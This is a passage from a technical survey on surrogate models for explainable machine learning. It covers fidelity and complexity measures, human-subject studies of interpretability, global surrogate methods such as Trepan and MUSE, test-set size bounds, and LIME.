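The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast the weights fall with distance. A sample at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at $2\sigma$ has a weight of 0.018. Distant samples can still dominate if there are enough of them. A thousand samples at $2\sigma$ have a combined weight of 18, compared with 3.7 for ten samples at $\sigma$. A supposedly local fit may then depend mostly on inputs far from the query, and we cannot tell this from the total weighted error. This total also grows with the number of samples, so totals computed from different numbers of samples are not comparable.

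The worst-case error, used for $x^2$ earlier, is the largest gap $|f(x) - T(x)|$ anywhere in the region. Rao recommends it for safety-critical uses and proves that the average gap can never exceed it. A worst-case guarantee therefore still holds if the mix of inputs changes, such as when a bank starts lending to younger customers. But the worst-case error doesn't reflect how often large gaps occur. With yes-or-no outputs it is useless for most purposes, because a surrogate with a single disagreement scores 1, the same as one that is always wrong. It is also hard to measure by querying. The largest gap in a sample is only a lower bound, because the sample may not include the worst input.

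### Counting the parts of a surrogate

A surrogate can do well on all these measures and still be unreadable. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) audited explanations of retinal images and reported an $R^2$ of 0.85 for their most faithful surrogate. That surrogate was built with XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, which is a family of models that banks treat as black boxes.

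Most measures of complexity count parts. For a tree, *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) gives the depth (the longest path from the first question to an answer), the total number of nodes, and the number of leaves, which equals the number of rules one can read off the tree. A tree of depth ten can have from 11 to 1,024 leaves. Depth matters to a loan officer who follows one path for one borrower, while an auditor who wants to know the whole tree has to read every leaf. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues count the non-zero weights. For rule lists, the natural counts are the rules and the conditions in each.

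Two sets of ten rules can take very different amounts of work to apply. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of turning random forests into readable models, including inTrees and SIRUS. inTrees produces an ordered list, and the reader stops at the first rule that applies. SIRUS adds up the weighted results of all its rules. Each rule contributes one value if its conditions hold and a different value if they don't, so the reader has to evaluate all ten for every prediction.

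*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) looked at SIRUS and two other methods that add up rules, and found three patterns that make predictions hard to trace but that a count of rules does not measure. Rules about the same features can push the prediction in opposite directions. Several rules can use the same feature with nested thresholds, such as scores below 750, below 700 and below 650, so their effects accumulate without a clear boundary. Many rules can also apply to the same case at once.

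Complexity counts are even less reliable for comparing different types of model. SLIM, also in the comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues, grows a tree with a linear model in each leaf. With four leaves and six features, the tree can contain 24 weights and three thresholds, but counting only its leaves would make it look as simple as any other four-leaf tree.

The number of weights in a linear model can't be converted to a number of leaves in a tree at a fixed rate either. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as one feature increases, a linear model needs one weight, while a tree with a constant in each leaf needs 50 leaves to keep the worst-case error at 0.01. But if the black box outputs "yes" only when exactly one of two conditions holds, a tree can reproduce it with four leaves, and no weighted sum of the two conditions with a cutoff can.

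Which type of surrogate helps people most also depends on the data the black box was trained on, and on whether they have the explanation in front of them. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six attributes, and imitated them with linear models and decision trees. They then asked 340 participants to predict the networks' outputs. The linear models' weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and the trees helped most with the mushrooms. Participants' accuracy fell significantly when they had to work from memory with a tree, but not with the weights.

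### Complexity in bits

The complexity of trees and linear models can be compared by *description length*, the number of bits needed to write each model down. Suppose there are 16 features, so that naming one takes 4 bits, and every threshold and weight is stored in 8 bits. A tree with three splits then takes 36 bits for the splits, 7 for its shape and 4 for the yes-or-no labels on its leaves, or 47 in total. A linear model with three non-zero weights takes 36 bits for the weights and 8 for the constant term, or 44 in total, so the two are about equally complex. If we store the weights and the constant in 16 bits instead, the linear model takes 76 bits and looks much more complex than the tree, so the comparison depends on how the models are encoded.

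Rao avoids choosing a code by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the surrogate:

$$K(T) = \min\{|p| : U(p, x) = T(x) \text{ for all } x\}.$$

Here $p$ is a program, $|p|$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. The choice of machine matters only up to a constant. To run a program written for machine $U_1$ on machine $U_2$, we can put a translator in front of it, and the translator's length does not depend on the program. The same works in the other direction, so for every surrogate

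$$|K_{U_1}(T) - K_{U_2}(T)| \le c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the two machines.

Rao notes that the constant becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions, but surrogates are supposed to be simple. If the translator takes 5,000 bits, the theorem does not guarantee that the simpler of two 50-bit surrogates on one machine is also the simpler on another. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore better suited to theorems about large models than to choosing between two small trees.

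Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can work it out for every function. If such an algorithm existed, we could write a short program that uses it to search all finite tables of inputs and outputs for one with a complexity above a million bits, and then returns that table's outputs. This short program would compute a function that supposedly needs a program longer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. We can find an upper limit on a particular surrogate's complexity by writing a program for it, but in general we cannot prove that no shorter program exists.

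Bressan and colleagues took a different approach and asked what a measure must satisfy for their theorems on decision trees to carry over to it. They start from a set of simple yes-or-no questions and consider every model that we can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". A *graded complexity measure* $\Gamma$ gives each such model a whole number, zero or more, under four conditions:

$$\Gamma(h) = 0 \text{ for each simple question } h,$$
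$$\Gamma(T_1 \text{ or } T_2) \le 1 + \Gamma(T_1) + \Gamma(T_2),$$
$$\Gamma(T_1 \text{ and } T_2) \le 1 + \Gamma(T_1) + \Gamma(T_2),$$
$$\Gamma(\text{not } T) \le 1 + \Gamma(T).$$

The statement "the score is at most 748 and the borrower is behind" has a complexity of at most 1, and its negation has a complexity of at most 2. Tree depth qualifies as a complexity measure if a single question counts as zero. The size of a logic circuit also qualifies.

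All four conditions set upper limits on complexity, and none requires it to grow. Bressan and colleagues point out that a measure that is zero for every model therefore qualifies, although it would be of no interest. Some sensible measures do not qualify. For example, if rules interfere with each other, the effort of reading them might grow with the number of pairs. Ten rules make 45 pairs, but two such sets combined make 190, well above the 91 that the conditions allow. Being graded is thus a technical condition for certain theorems, and we still need evidence about readers to know whether a graded measure tracks readability.

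One study suggests that short programs are not always easy to understand. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. The participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did best if the algorithm followed a concept that came readily to mind, formed a single idea and matched their own understanding of it. If even one of these conditions failed, they did little better than guessing. Some algorithms that used large language models were predictable, while some that only counted words were not. The participants had only examples to go on, and a written surrogate could have listed the words to count. Still, a surrogate based on one familiar concept may be easier to use than one that takes fewer bits to describe.

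### How much complexity people can follow

Researchers mostly set $\kappa$ by convention. Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of features at a constant $K$, which is 10 in their image example. They suggest that $K$ could be as large as the user can handle, or vary between inputs, but leave this to future work. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* limits its example tree to a depth of three, and Fossemò and colleagues allowed five rules. Some methods have no such setting. One that Mairhöfer and colleagues tested picks the most typical tree from the forest, whatever its size.

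*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on this question, with 3,800 participants in total. The first experiment involved 1,250 people and linear models of New York apartment prices. Some participants got a model with two features and others got one with eight, and within each group only some saw the weights. The researchers chose apartments for which the models' rounded predictions nearly always matched, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

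People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. Their advantage over the other three groups was about 0.9 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistic, $t(994) = -12.06$. People who saw all eight weights did worst, by about 0.6 standard deviations, so seeing the weights made their guesses worse. LIME's image example uses more features, ten, but it is only loosely comparable because LIME highlights parts of a picture, and viewers don't have to do arithmetic with them.

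Being able to predict the model did not make people better at using it. They followed the transparent two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one ($p = 0.5$). For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the mistake, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. In a later experiment, this difference essentially disappeared once people saw a note that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the detail overwhelmed people. The study used the models themselves, not surrogates, but reading a surrogate requires the same arithmetic.

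Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They ran six experiments with sets of rules about which meals or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They varied the number of rules from 2 to 10, the number of terms in each rule's output from 2 to 5, the number of newly defined concepts from 1 to 5, and how often the same condition appeared.

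Each extra rule added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, and each extra output term added about two. A new concept added about six seconds. Repeated conditions had no significant effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out inside the rules than when it had its own name and definition. Shortening a surrogate's rules by defining new terms may therefore make the surrogate slower to read.

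None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they asked people to put accuracy first, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. The type of question mattered more. People were slower and less accurate when asked whether a change to the input would alter the answer than when they only had to apply the rules.

A cap on the number of features may also help people predict a model without helping them choose between models. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether people could tell from explanations which of two models was more accurate. The number of features had no detectable effect (estimate 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.06).

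### Can one complexity threshold suit every reader?

A single limit on complexity probably won't suit every reader. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the rest had failed the practice questions. Many of those excluded were rushing to get paid, but the results still describe only people who had already shown that they could follow such rules. Complexity also depends on expertise. Popowski and colleagues point out that American hate speech law may be a single idea to a constitutional lawyer and many separate conditions to anyone else. The psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind doesn't settle the limit either, because an item can be a whole familiar concept.

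A threshold is easier to defend if it is set for a specific reader and task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue for judging interpretability by how users behave, which suggests a way to set $\kappa$. A bank could test trees of several sizes on its loan officers and choose the largest tree whose answer nine in ten officers can work out within a minute.

Such a test also tells us how to trade complexity against error. Let $R(x)$ be the answer that a reader gets from the surrogate. If the reader is wrong about the black box, then either the reader misread the surrogate or the surrogate disagrees with the black box, so

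$$P\big(R(x) \neq f(x)\big) \;\le\; P\big(R(x) \neq T(x)\big) + P\big(T(x) \neq f(x)\big).$$

Suppose a small tree disagrees with the black box on 8% of cases and officers misread the tree on 2%. The officers will be wrong about the black box on at most 10% of cases. If a larger tree disagrees on 3% of cases but officers misread it on 12%, the limit rises to 15%. The smaller tree therefore gives the bank a stronger guarantee, even though the larger one has better fidelity.

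### How much error to tolerate

There is little direct evidence on how much error readers can tolerate. In the closest experiment, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026) showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a highlight over the part of each curve that had supposedly decided its class. Depending on the group, the highlight covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part that had actually decided it. After some practice, participants predicted the AI's decisions on new curves.

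| Correctness of the highlight | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |

Compared with perfect highlights, the drop was 0.76 standard deviations at 70% and 0.87 at 55%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. This looks more like a threshold than a steady decline, since the explanations were already nearly worthless at 70%. The percentages do not carry over to surrogates, because they measure highlight overlap, not agreement between two models. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their actual performance only when the highlights were fully correct. This suggests more generally that readers may not notice when an explanation is too inaccurate to use, so whoever supplies it has to measure the error and set the limit.

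The relative tolerance $\varepsilon$ and the absolute tolerance $\delta$ need different justifications. Since $\varepsilon$ compares a surrogate with the best candidate, measurement precision limits how small it can usefully be. If we estimate 90% agreement from 1,000 inputs, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 would be very hard to check.

The absolute tolerance should depend on how much harm a wrong explanation does. If people will rely on the surrogate $n$ times, each wrong answer causes a loss of $c$, and the expected total loss must not exceed $B$, then $\delta$ can be at most $B/(nc)$. Often the two kinds of error cause different losses, and a single tolerance is too crude.

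Suppose that applicants use a surrogate of the bank's model to decide whether to apply. An applicant who wrongly expects a refusal misses out on a loan, which costs, say, \$1,000. One who wrongly expects approval wastes \$50 on the application. For the 1,000 applicants in the first table, the surrogate that predicts refusal for everyone makes 50 errors, all missed approvals, which cost \$50,000. The other surrogate makes 70 errors, but they cost only \$13,000 because 10 are missed approvals and 60 are false predictions of approval. If the costs of the two kinds of error were swapped, the totals would be \$2,500 and \$60,500, and predicting refusal for everyone would be cheaper. That surrogate would still explain nothing about who gets approved, so a limit on cost has to be combined with a minimum true-positive rate.

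## How is a global surrogate built for the inputs that matter?

To fit a global surrogate, we need a sample of the inputs that matter for the task, and different sampling methods can produce different surrogates.

### Choosing the region

Suppose a forest predicts default if a borrower is at least 30 days behind on payments and has a credit score of at most 750. We want a surrogate tree with a single split, and we have two candidates. The *arrears tree* predicts default for everyone who is at least 30 days behind, and the *score tree* predicts it for everyone with a score of at most 750.

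The bank has 1,000 borrowers. Of the 600 with scores of at most 750, 98 are at least 30 days behind. Only two of the 400 with higher scores are that far behind. We can also invent borrowers by spreading scores evenly from 300 to 850 and arrears evenly from 0 to 180 days.

| Agreement with the forest on | Arrears tree | Score tree |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's 1,000 borrowers | 99.8% | 49.8% |
| The 100 borrowers who are at least 30 days behind | 98% | 100% |
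| Invented borrowers, spread evenly | 84.8% | 86.4% |

The arrears tree disagrees with the forest on two of the bank's borrowers, while the score tree disagrees on 502. On the evenly spread invented borrowers, the score tree is the more accurate of the two, because five in six of them are at least 30 days behind. Fitting a one-question tree to the invented borrowers would therefore produce the score tree, which misdescribes the forest for half of the bank's customers. But a collections team deals only with people in arrears, and for them the score tree matches the forest exactly.

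The black box's training data is the most convenient sample for fitting the surrogate, but it can differ from the cases the model now handles. For example, a table of past loans leaves out applicants the bank rejected, so it is poorly suited to explaining a model that screens new applicants. Recent applications would be better, and the bank can use them before it knows how the loans turn out, because the black box supplies the labels. A sample spread evenly across the input space is mainly useful for finding odd behaviour on unusual inputs.

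### Sample, label, fit and test

Once we have chosen the region, the basic procedure has four steps:

1. Draw inputs from the region and divide them at random into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Run both sets through the black box and record its outputs.
3. Fit the surrogate to the outputs in the fitting set under a complexity limit, such as a maximum depth of three.
4. Compare the surrogate with the black box on the test set, and report the result together with the region and the surrogate's complexity.

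If the first surrogate isn't faithful enough and we try others on the same test set, each attempt makes the final fidelity score less trustworthy, because the surrogate we pick may have scored well on those inputs by chance.

A single fidelity figure for the whole region can also hide a branch with low fidelity. *ReasonX* therefore uses the fidelity at each leaf of a surrogate tree, the estimated probability that the black box gives the same answer as that leaf. A loan officer who follows one path through the tree needs the figure for the leaf at its end. For a set of rules, the equivalent is each rule's precision, a measure listed in the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025). *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth over regions where the black box behaves differently, and recommends flagging the regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

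A surrogate with high fidelity can also fail to reproduce the black box's advantage over simpler models. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found this with surrogates for neural networks, some of which predicted the real outcomes less well than linear models trained directly on the data. Suppose a bank bought a network for the 5% of applicants on whom it disagrees with a simple scoring rule. Used as a surrogate, the scoring rule would have 95% fidelity but would be wrong about every one of those applicants. One way to detect this is to measure fidelity separately on the inputs where the black box and a simple baseline disagree.

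### Trepan

The basic procedure fixes the sample before fitting starts. Each split in a tree divides that sample, so the lowest splits may depend on only a handful of cases. Trepan, described in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoids this by generating new inputs while the tree grows.

Trepan first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's outputs. It requires a minimum number of examples at a node before it chooses a split, 1,000 in the experiments. If too few training examples reach the node, Trepan generates more inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path from the root and uses the network to label them.

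The order in which the tree grows also differs from that of most tree learners. Trepan always expands the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$\text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs that reach the node and get the wrong answer there. A node with 30% of the inputs and 90% fidelity scores 0.03, so it comes before a node with 5% of the inputs and 60% fidelity, which scores 0.02. If the tree has to stop early, it has already dealt with the largest sources of disagreement.

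Trepan's splits can combine several conditions. An *m-of-n* split tests whether at least $m$ of $n$ conditions hold, such as at least two of "score below 700", "behind on payments" and "interest rate above 7%". An ordinary tree needs five splits to express this example. Trepan starts from the best single condition and adds others as long as they improve the split.

Trepan turns a node into a leaf once there is 95% confidence that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs that reach it. If all the answers agree, an exact calculation shows that 59 are enough, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Trepan also stops growing the tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 splits.

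They tested Trepan on four datasets, covering heart disease, US congressional voting records and two problems in DNA analysis. For comparison, they trained ordinary trees on the true labels with C4.5, a standard tree learner.

| Data | Trepan's fidelity | Splits in Trepan's tree | Conditions in those splits | Splits in C4.5's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
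| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Trepan's trees also predicted the true labels better than C4.5's on all four datasets, for example with 81.8% accuracy against 71.0% for heart disease. But each split has two to four conditions for a reader to work through, so the trees are more complex than their number of splits suggests. On the promoter dataset, Trepan's tree agreed with the true labels (87.6%) more often than with the network it was trained to imitate (85.7%).

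Trepan generates inputs by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, which ignores how features go together. Among the bank's borrowers, 40% have scores above 750 and 10% are behind, so independent draws would give 4% of the generated borrowers both properties, but only 0.2% of real borrowers have both. Trepan may therefore use splits on kinds of borrowers that are very rare in reality.

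### Model extraction

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also generated new queries at each node but drew them from a better model of the data. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs, which describes the data as several overlapping clusters. Features still vary independently within a cluster, but the clusters together can capture patterns such as high scores going with low arrears.

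The mixture also makes it easy to sample inputs for nodes deep in the tree. Bastani and colleagues work out how much of each cluster satisfies a node's conditions, pick a cluster in proportion, and draw each feature from the permitted range, so every draw reaches the node. Drawing from the whole distribution and discarding inputs that don't reach the node is simpler but takes many more draws. If every split halves the data, about one draw in a thousand reaches a node ten levels down, so 1,000 usable inputs take about a million draws.

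In one experiment, the method was used to explain a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. The forest was trained on only 404 patients, too few for more than a few splits, but the method could use 1,000 new inputs for each estimate.

They compared their trees with CART, another standard tree learner, on 12 further combinations of data and black box. Their trees had higher fidelity on all 12, though the gains ranged from small to substantial. Fidelity was measured by $F_1$, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct. It rose from 0.945 to 0.957 for a forest trained on breast cancer data, and from 0.818 to 0.900 for a forest trained on prostate cancer data. The prostate data covers only 97 patients, so its test sets were small.

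Bastani and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, their tree converges to the *exact greedy tree* as the number of samples per node grows. This is the tree that the same split-by-split procedure would produce with unlimited data. Sampling error therefore vanishes in the limit, but the theorem doesn't show that the exact greedy tree is a good surrogate. Bressan and colleagues point out that it takes the depth as given and doesn't bound the depth needed.

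### Rules for chosen subgroups

Trepan and model extraction both improve fidelity one split at a time and limit the tree's size to keep it readable. In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) combine fidelity and readability in a single objective. Their method, MUSE, produces rules on two levels. An outer condition selects a subgroup, such as patients who smoke and don't exercise, and the inner rules describe what the black box predicts for that subgroup.

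MUSE starts from a large pool of candidate conditions, each true of at least 1% of the data, and searches for the combination of rules with the best weighted total of five quantities. The total rewards rules that cover many cases, and penalises disagreement with the black box, overlap between rules, the number of conditions, and features that appear in both an outer condition and its inner rules. MUSE also sets hard limits, which in the experiments were 20 rules, five subgroups, and seven conditions in any outer or inner part.

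Finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Lakkaraju and colleagues use a local search that guarantees about a fifth of the best possible total. This ensures almost nothing about fidelity, so the case for MUSE depends on its experiments. The guarantee is weak because they subtract each penalty from a very large constant to keep every term positive. An empty set of rules has no penalties, so it already gets nearly the full total. With equal weights and 100 candidate conditions at each level, it gets more than 99.9%.

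In the main experiment, the black box was a five-layer neural network that predicted depression from the records of about 33,000 people. MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017), an earlier paper by the same group, reported about 85% for what appears to be the same comparison. At either fidelity, the surrogate disagrees with the network about at least one person in seven, and 20 rules averaging ten conditions each would contain 200 conditions.

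A user can also name the features of interest, and MUSE then builds the outer conditions only from those. In a 33-person study, participants answered 94.5% of questions about MUSE's rules correctly, against 89.2% and 83.7% for two other kinds of rules. Another 11 participants, who saw rules organised around the features in each question, got 98.3% right and took 78 seconds instead of 160. The questions tested whether people could read the rules, not whether the rules described the network correctly.

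Naming features changes how MUSE arranges the rules, but MUSE still counts disagreements over the whole dataset. If only smokers matter, it makes more sense to fit and test a surrogate on smokers alone.

### Recent ways of choosing queries

Several methods from 2026 deal with the gap between generated inputs and real ones. *GEAR* (2026) concerns tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new table straight away. It trains a smaller model on the large model's predictions in two stages. The first stage uses generated rows to query the large model on additional inputs, and the second uses real data to refocus the small model on inputs that occur in practice.

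Such work usually aims for a small model that is fast and accurate, which affects the choice of training labels. For its comparisons, *MotherTree* (2026) trains small models on a mixture of a foundation model's labels and the original training labels. This may well make the small models more accurate, but it makes them worse surrogates, because the original labels teach them to differ from the foundation model wherever it is wrong.

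Another approach defines the region by the inputs that arrive during use. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) builds a tree from the decisions of a language model that supervises another system. Its rules start short, and a rule gains a condition only when the language model contradicts it. The tree takes over a type of case only after the language model has confirmed the rule in more than one episode, and all other cases go to the language model. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026), an input that no existing rule covers triggers an update of the surrogate. Both methods refine the surrogate on cases that occur in use, but because it keeps changing, a fidelity figure applies only to the version that was tested.

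### How many test inputs are enough?

To check an absolute tolerance, we need to know how far the agreement on a test set can be from the agreement on the whole region. Let $p$ be the true agreement rate and $\hat p$ the rate on $n$ independent test inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of $t = \sqrt{\ln 40 / (2n)}$ at 95% confidence.

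| Test inputs | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 18,445 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin in percentage points | 13.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The margin doesn't depend on the size of the black box or the number of features. It is wider than the two points given earlier for 90% agreement on 1,000 inputs because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every agreement rate, while the earlier figure used an approximation specific to 90%.

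When the agreement rate is high, an exact binomial calculation allows many more disagreements than Hoeffding's inequality does. Suppose we want to be 95% sure that a surrogate disagrees with the black box on at most 5% of inputs. With 1,000 test inputs, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality allows up to 11 disagreements, and the exact calculation allows up to 38.

Both calculations assume that we draw the test inputs independently from the region and fix the surrogate before looking at the results. If we compare 100 surrogates on the same 1,000 inputs and keep the best, the Hoeffding margin grows from 4.3 to 6.4 points. Results on generated inputs apply only to the distribution that generated them.

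Small groups need their own samples. If 1,000 test inputs fall evenly into the eight leaves of a tree, each leaf gets 125 and the margin for a single leaf is about 12 points. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about two of the bank's high-scoring borrowers in arrears. It is better to collect such cases deliberately, which takes fairly little effort because the black box can label them immediately.

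### Comparing a surrogate with the best possible tree

A relative tolerance is harder to check because it requires knowing the lowest error in the candidate class. Standard tree learners don't provide this value because they are *greedy*, meaning they choose each split for its immediate benefit and never revise it.

A greedy tree can be far from the best one. Suppose a black box outputs "yes" if exactly one of two conditions holds, and each condition holds for half of the inputs, independently of the other. Neither condition alone helps predict the output. If a third feature matches the output 51% of the time, a greedy learner splits on that feature first. With a depth limit of two, its tree disagrees with the black box on 49% of inputs, although a tree that splits on the two conditions would match it perfectly. More queries don't help, since the exact greedy tree makes the same first split.

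Optimal-tree solvers search the whole class of possible trees, usually by branch and bound. As *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes, the solver divides the trees into groups, calculates the lowest error that any tree in a group could have, and discards the group if a tree already found does at least as well. The solvers are normally used on true labels, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that the black box's outputs can replace those labels.

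The main obstacle is the number of possible trees. A feature with 10,000 distinct values has 9,999 possible thresholds. Sixteen such features give about 160,000 possible splits, so there are about four quadrillion ways to choose the three splits of a depth-two tree. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) reports that the solver Quant-BnB does not get beyond depth three on numerical data. ConTree, published in 2025, can find optimal trees of depth four on medium-sized datasets in a reasonable time. A tree of that depth has up to 15 splits, which is Craven and Shavlik's limit, so the solvers can handle many of the trees that people could read.

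For deeper trees, Kiossou and colleagues developed CA-ConTree, which starts close to the greedy choices and gradually tries larger departures from them. They gave each solver ten minutes on 16 datasets, which had 720 to about 196,000 training examples, and fitted the trees to the true labels. At depth five, CA-ConTree beat the greedy C4.5 on 13 of the 16 datasets. Its test accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher on average over all 16, and the largest gain was 6.7 points. ConTree did worse than C4.5 on average, because a search that stops early can leave a poor tree. In most of these cases, greedy fitting lost little accuracy compared with CA-ConTree. But a search that runs out of time doesn't prove that its tree is the best, so it can't be used to certify a relative tolerance.

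A completed search proves only that no tree in the class has a lower error on the fitting sample. Hoeffding's inequality lets us derive a bound for the whole region. The best tree for the region has a sample error no lower than the solver's minimum, and its sample error is unlikely to be far above its error on the region. So, with high probability, the solver's minimum minus a margin is a lower bound on the error that any tree in the class can have on the region.

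For example, suppose a solver proves that every tree of depth four disagrees with the black box on at least 6% of 10,000 inputs, and our surrogate disagrees on 7% of 10,000 fresh ones. With 95% confidence, the surrogate's excess error is then at most the 1-point difference plus two margins of about 1.4 points each, or about 3.7 percentage points. The bound also holds for a greedy tree, as long as a solver has found the minimum, but it compares the surrogate only with trees of depth four.

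An exact surrogate is possible if the black box is a collection of trees and we can see inside it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or boosted model can be turned into a single tree of minimal size that always gives the same output. Even the smallest such tree can be enormous. Suppose a forest has 101 trees that each ask one question about a different feature, and the majority vote decides the output. In an equivalent single tree, every path must include at least 51 questions to settle the majority, so the tree has at least $2^{51}$ leaves, or more than two quadrillion.

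## How is a local surrogate built around one input?

A dataset rarely contains enough inputs close to the one we want to explain. Local methods therefore generate variations of that input, label them with the black box and fit a simple model to the labelled variations. The methods differ in how they generate the variations, how they measure closeness and what kind of model they fit.

### LIME step by step

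Suppose a classifier gives the two-word film review "Not bad" an 80% probability of being positive, and we want to know why. The classifier may convert words into long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, describes the input with readable on/off features. Each feature is 1 if a recognisable part of the input is present and 0 if it is missing. The parts are words in a text and patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. LIME greys out the missing patches.

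LIME then removes parts at random. It picks how many parts to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones, so variations of a long text lose about half their words on average. The black box labels every variation, and LIME gives each one a weight that falls with its distance from the query. Ribeiro and colleagues use Euclidean distance for images and cosine distance for text, which depends on how much two texts' words overlap. LIME then fits a linear model to the weighted variations.

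A two-word review has only four versions. Suppose the sample contains each of them equally often, and every missing word halves the weight.

| Version | Weight | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bad | 1 | 80% | 71% |
| Not | 0.5 | 40% | 58% |
| Bad | 0.5 | 10% | 28% |
| (no words) | 0.25 | 50% | 14% |

The linear model with the lowest weighted squared error is

$$T = 0.14 + 0.43\,[\text{not}] + 0.13\,[\text{bad}],$$

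where each bracket is 1 if the word is present. "Bad" gets a positive weight because removing it from "Not bad" halves the probability. That is correct close to this review, but it would mislead anyone who applied it to the word on its own. The surrogate is also nine points too low on the review itself, since a weighted sum can't express that "not" reverses "bad".

For longer texts, LIME also uses the lasso to limit the number of words in the explanation. Most of the running time goes to querying the black box. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

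The readable features limit what an explanation can contain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A list of image patches cannot explain that label, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

### Weighted samples and the sharp ball

The formal definition of a local explanation requires a small error on the ball of radius $r$ around the query. LIME has no radius, and every sample counts at least a little. Still, the two are related. With LIME's weights $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$, each sample inside the ball has a weight of at least $e^{-r^2/\sigma^2}$, so

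$$\sum_{D(x^*,z)\le r} \big(f(z)-T(z)\big)^2 \;\le\; e^{r^2/\sigma^2} \sum_{\text{all } z} e^{-D(x^*,z)^2/\sigma^2}\big(f(z)-T(z)\big)^2.$$

For a ball whose radius equals the bandwidth, the factor in front is about 2.7, so a small weighted error keeps the total squared error in the ball small. But if the ball contains only two samples, a total squared error of 0.5 could mean that the surrogate is off by 0.5 on both. The bound also covers only the inputs that LIME tried, while the definition covers every input in the ball. For example, LIME would never test "Not good", although it differs from "Not bad" by a single word.

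For numerical features, we can draw samples from the ball directly. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu use a procedure from LEMON, an earlier method. It picks a random direction by drawing a Gaussian vector and scaling it to length one, then picks a distance. To fill a ball in $n$ dimensions evenly, the distance must be $rU^{1/n}$, where $U$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When $n$ is large, most of the volume lies near the surface. With ten features, half the samples are more than $0.93r$ from the query. Shrestha and colleagues mostly use a different distribution of distances, which imitates LIME's weights but stops at a maximum radius.

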